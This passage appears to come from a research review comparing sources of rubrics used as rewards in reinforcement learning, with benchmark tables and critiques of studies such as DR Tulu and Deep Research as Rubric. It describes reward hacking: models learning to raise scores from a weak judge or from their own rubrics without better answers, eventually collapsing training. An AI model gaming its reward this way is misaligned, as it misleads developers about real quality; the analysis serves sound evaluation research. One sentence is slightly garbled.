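
The 1.1-point lead of model-written rubrics over physicians' rubrics as a reward is probably too small to mean much. A real advantage would be surprising, because HealthBench also grades answers with physicians' rubrics. In another experiment on the same benchmark, also with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers, the trained model scored 37.2%. That is 1.3 points above 35.9%, a larger difference than the lead.

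Removing the criteria about likely mistakes did not change that 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that predicting which mistakes will matter is hard for a model. *DR Tulu*'s generator has an easier task because it sees the mistakes before it writes the criteria.

GPT-4o-mini was also the judge for the team's HealthBench evaluations. The later studies of exploitation show that a model can learn to get higher scores from this judge without writing better answers, so some of the measured improvement may not be real. A stronger judge from another developer would have given a better estimate of how much the reference answers helped.

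*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives more support to human-written criteria. Training on them beat training on o3-mini's rubrics in seven of nine comparisons, by up to 9.4 points. This is compatible with Gunjal and colleagues' results if o3-mini worked from the prompts alone, because in their results the physicians' rubrics also beat rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers.

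Model-written rubrics can also differ in how well they work as rewards. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with Rubricon's rubrics, and the model performed 4.5% better on HealthBench than when trained with rubrics from recursive decomposition.

### Rubrics written by the model being trained

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) treats writing a rubric as a research task. An agent first searches for facts, points of disagreement and common mistakes, without answering the question. A model then turns the findings into yes-or-no criteria. One criterion might require at least two examples of a method, and another might forbid a particular false claim. About a quarter of GPT-5's criteria forbid something. The reward is the share of criteria that the answer meets.

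The team trained a version of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts, changing only the source of the rubrics. In one version, the model researched and wrote its own rubrics, trained on them, and then repeated the process twice. This table shows the result after the third round:

| Source of rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | LocalSearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 36.0 | 50.8 | 73.8 | 81.8 |
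| Supplied with the datasets | 73.2 | 42.6 | 37.1 | 54.3 | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 74.8 | 80.3 |
| Gemini | 71.7 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 57.3 | 75.0 | 83.8 |
| The model itself | 72.4 | 39.5 | 36.4 | 55.8 | 78.0 | 85.3 |

The rubrics supplied with the benchmarks did better than the model's own on all three research and search tasks (left), which most resemble open-ended requests. On DeepResearchBench, the model's own rubrics brought almost no improvement over the starting model. The paper concludes that the model's own rubrics match or exceed the supplied ones, but this holds only for the three multiple-choice tests (right).

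Chance may also explain part of the lead on the multiple-choice tests. The team used at most 400 questions from each, so the standard error of a difference between two models is roughly 3 points. The 6.5-point lead on MMLU-Pro is about twice that, but the 1.5-point lead on GPQA is well within it. Extra training doesn't seem to explain the lead, because a fresh copy of the starting model did about as well when trained with only the third-round rubrics.

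This is also not a comparison between a model's knowledge and human expertise, because the model searches before it writes its criteria, so they draw on outside sources. Models also wrote most of the supplied rubrics. Of the 1,000 training prompts, 300 came from ResearchQA and 400 from Gunjal and colleagues' datasets, where models wrote the criteria from survey articles or reference answers. Only the 200 HealthBench prompts came with criteria written by physicians.

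The share of the model's rubrics that contained a numerical threshold rose from 3.8% in the first round to 41.7% in the second. The paper counts these rubrics as "verifiable", but it identified them with a program that looked for symbols such as ≥ followed by a digit. The program would count a criterion that the coffee talk cite "≥ 3 studies", even if nobody needs three, but not a criterion against treating the correlation as proof.

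Repeating the process too often can ruin the model. When the team continued the rounds with a 30-billion-parameter model, the model's average score on the research and search tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training failed completely in the fifth. The model that had learned to exploit its rubrics also wrote the next set, so each round passed on the distortions of the previous one.

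The share of rewards at or near 0 or 1 gave a warning one round earlier, rising from 5.4% in the second round to 19.5% in the third. The team recommends stopping when this share exceeds both 15% and twice its previous value. The same pattern appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model, but the rule needs testing on models that were not used to develop it.

### When a useful reward is a poor measure

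A reward only has to rank one model's answers to the same prompt. Hong and colleagues found that generated rubrics inflated scores. This inflation would do no harm in GRPO if it raised every answer's score by the same amount, but it would mislead a developer who needs a fixed pass mark.

Rewards can also mislead when used to compare models. *DR Tulu* compares a model trained on example reports before reinforcement learning with one that skipped this step. The model that skipped it earned the higher training reward but did far worse on the benchmarks. Within a single run, reward and benchmark scores usually rose together, so the reward was more useful for tracking one model than for choosing between two.

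A requirement that all eight answers meet, such as the earlier one about calling an ambulance, gives no training signal, but an evaluation should still include it. *DR Tulu*'s method would delete such a requirement if the generator had added it during training.

Rubrics that reward coverage can rank worse answers above better ones. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model wrote rubrics for sections of research papers, and the initial versions scored model-written text above expert writing. They listed so many claims and methods that a section scored best when it read like a miniature paper, and experts lost points for sensibly leaving things out. A model then repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics, using examples where the experts had scored lower. By the fourth revision, the experts scored higher. The revisions required knowing in advance which texts experts had written,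 and the revised rubrics might still misjudge a model trained to score well on them.

HealthBench and ResearchQA, the benchmarks behind these training results, also use rubrics that mostly reward answers for what they include. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports the same conflict on HealthBench between judgements made with and without a rubric. A source of criteria that teaches a model to write longer, fuller answers could therefore look better on these benchmarks than it would to users. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem but provide little evidence about open-ended answers. A stronger comparison would train a separate model on each source's criteria and have experts choose between the models' answers without seeing any rubric.
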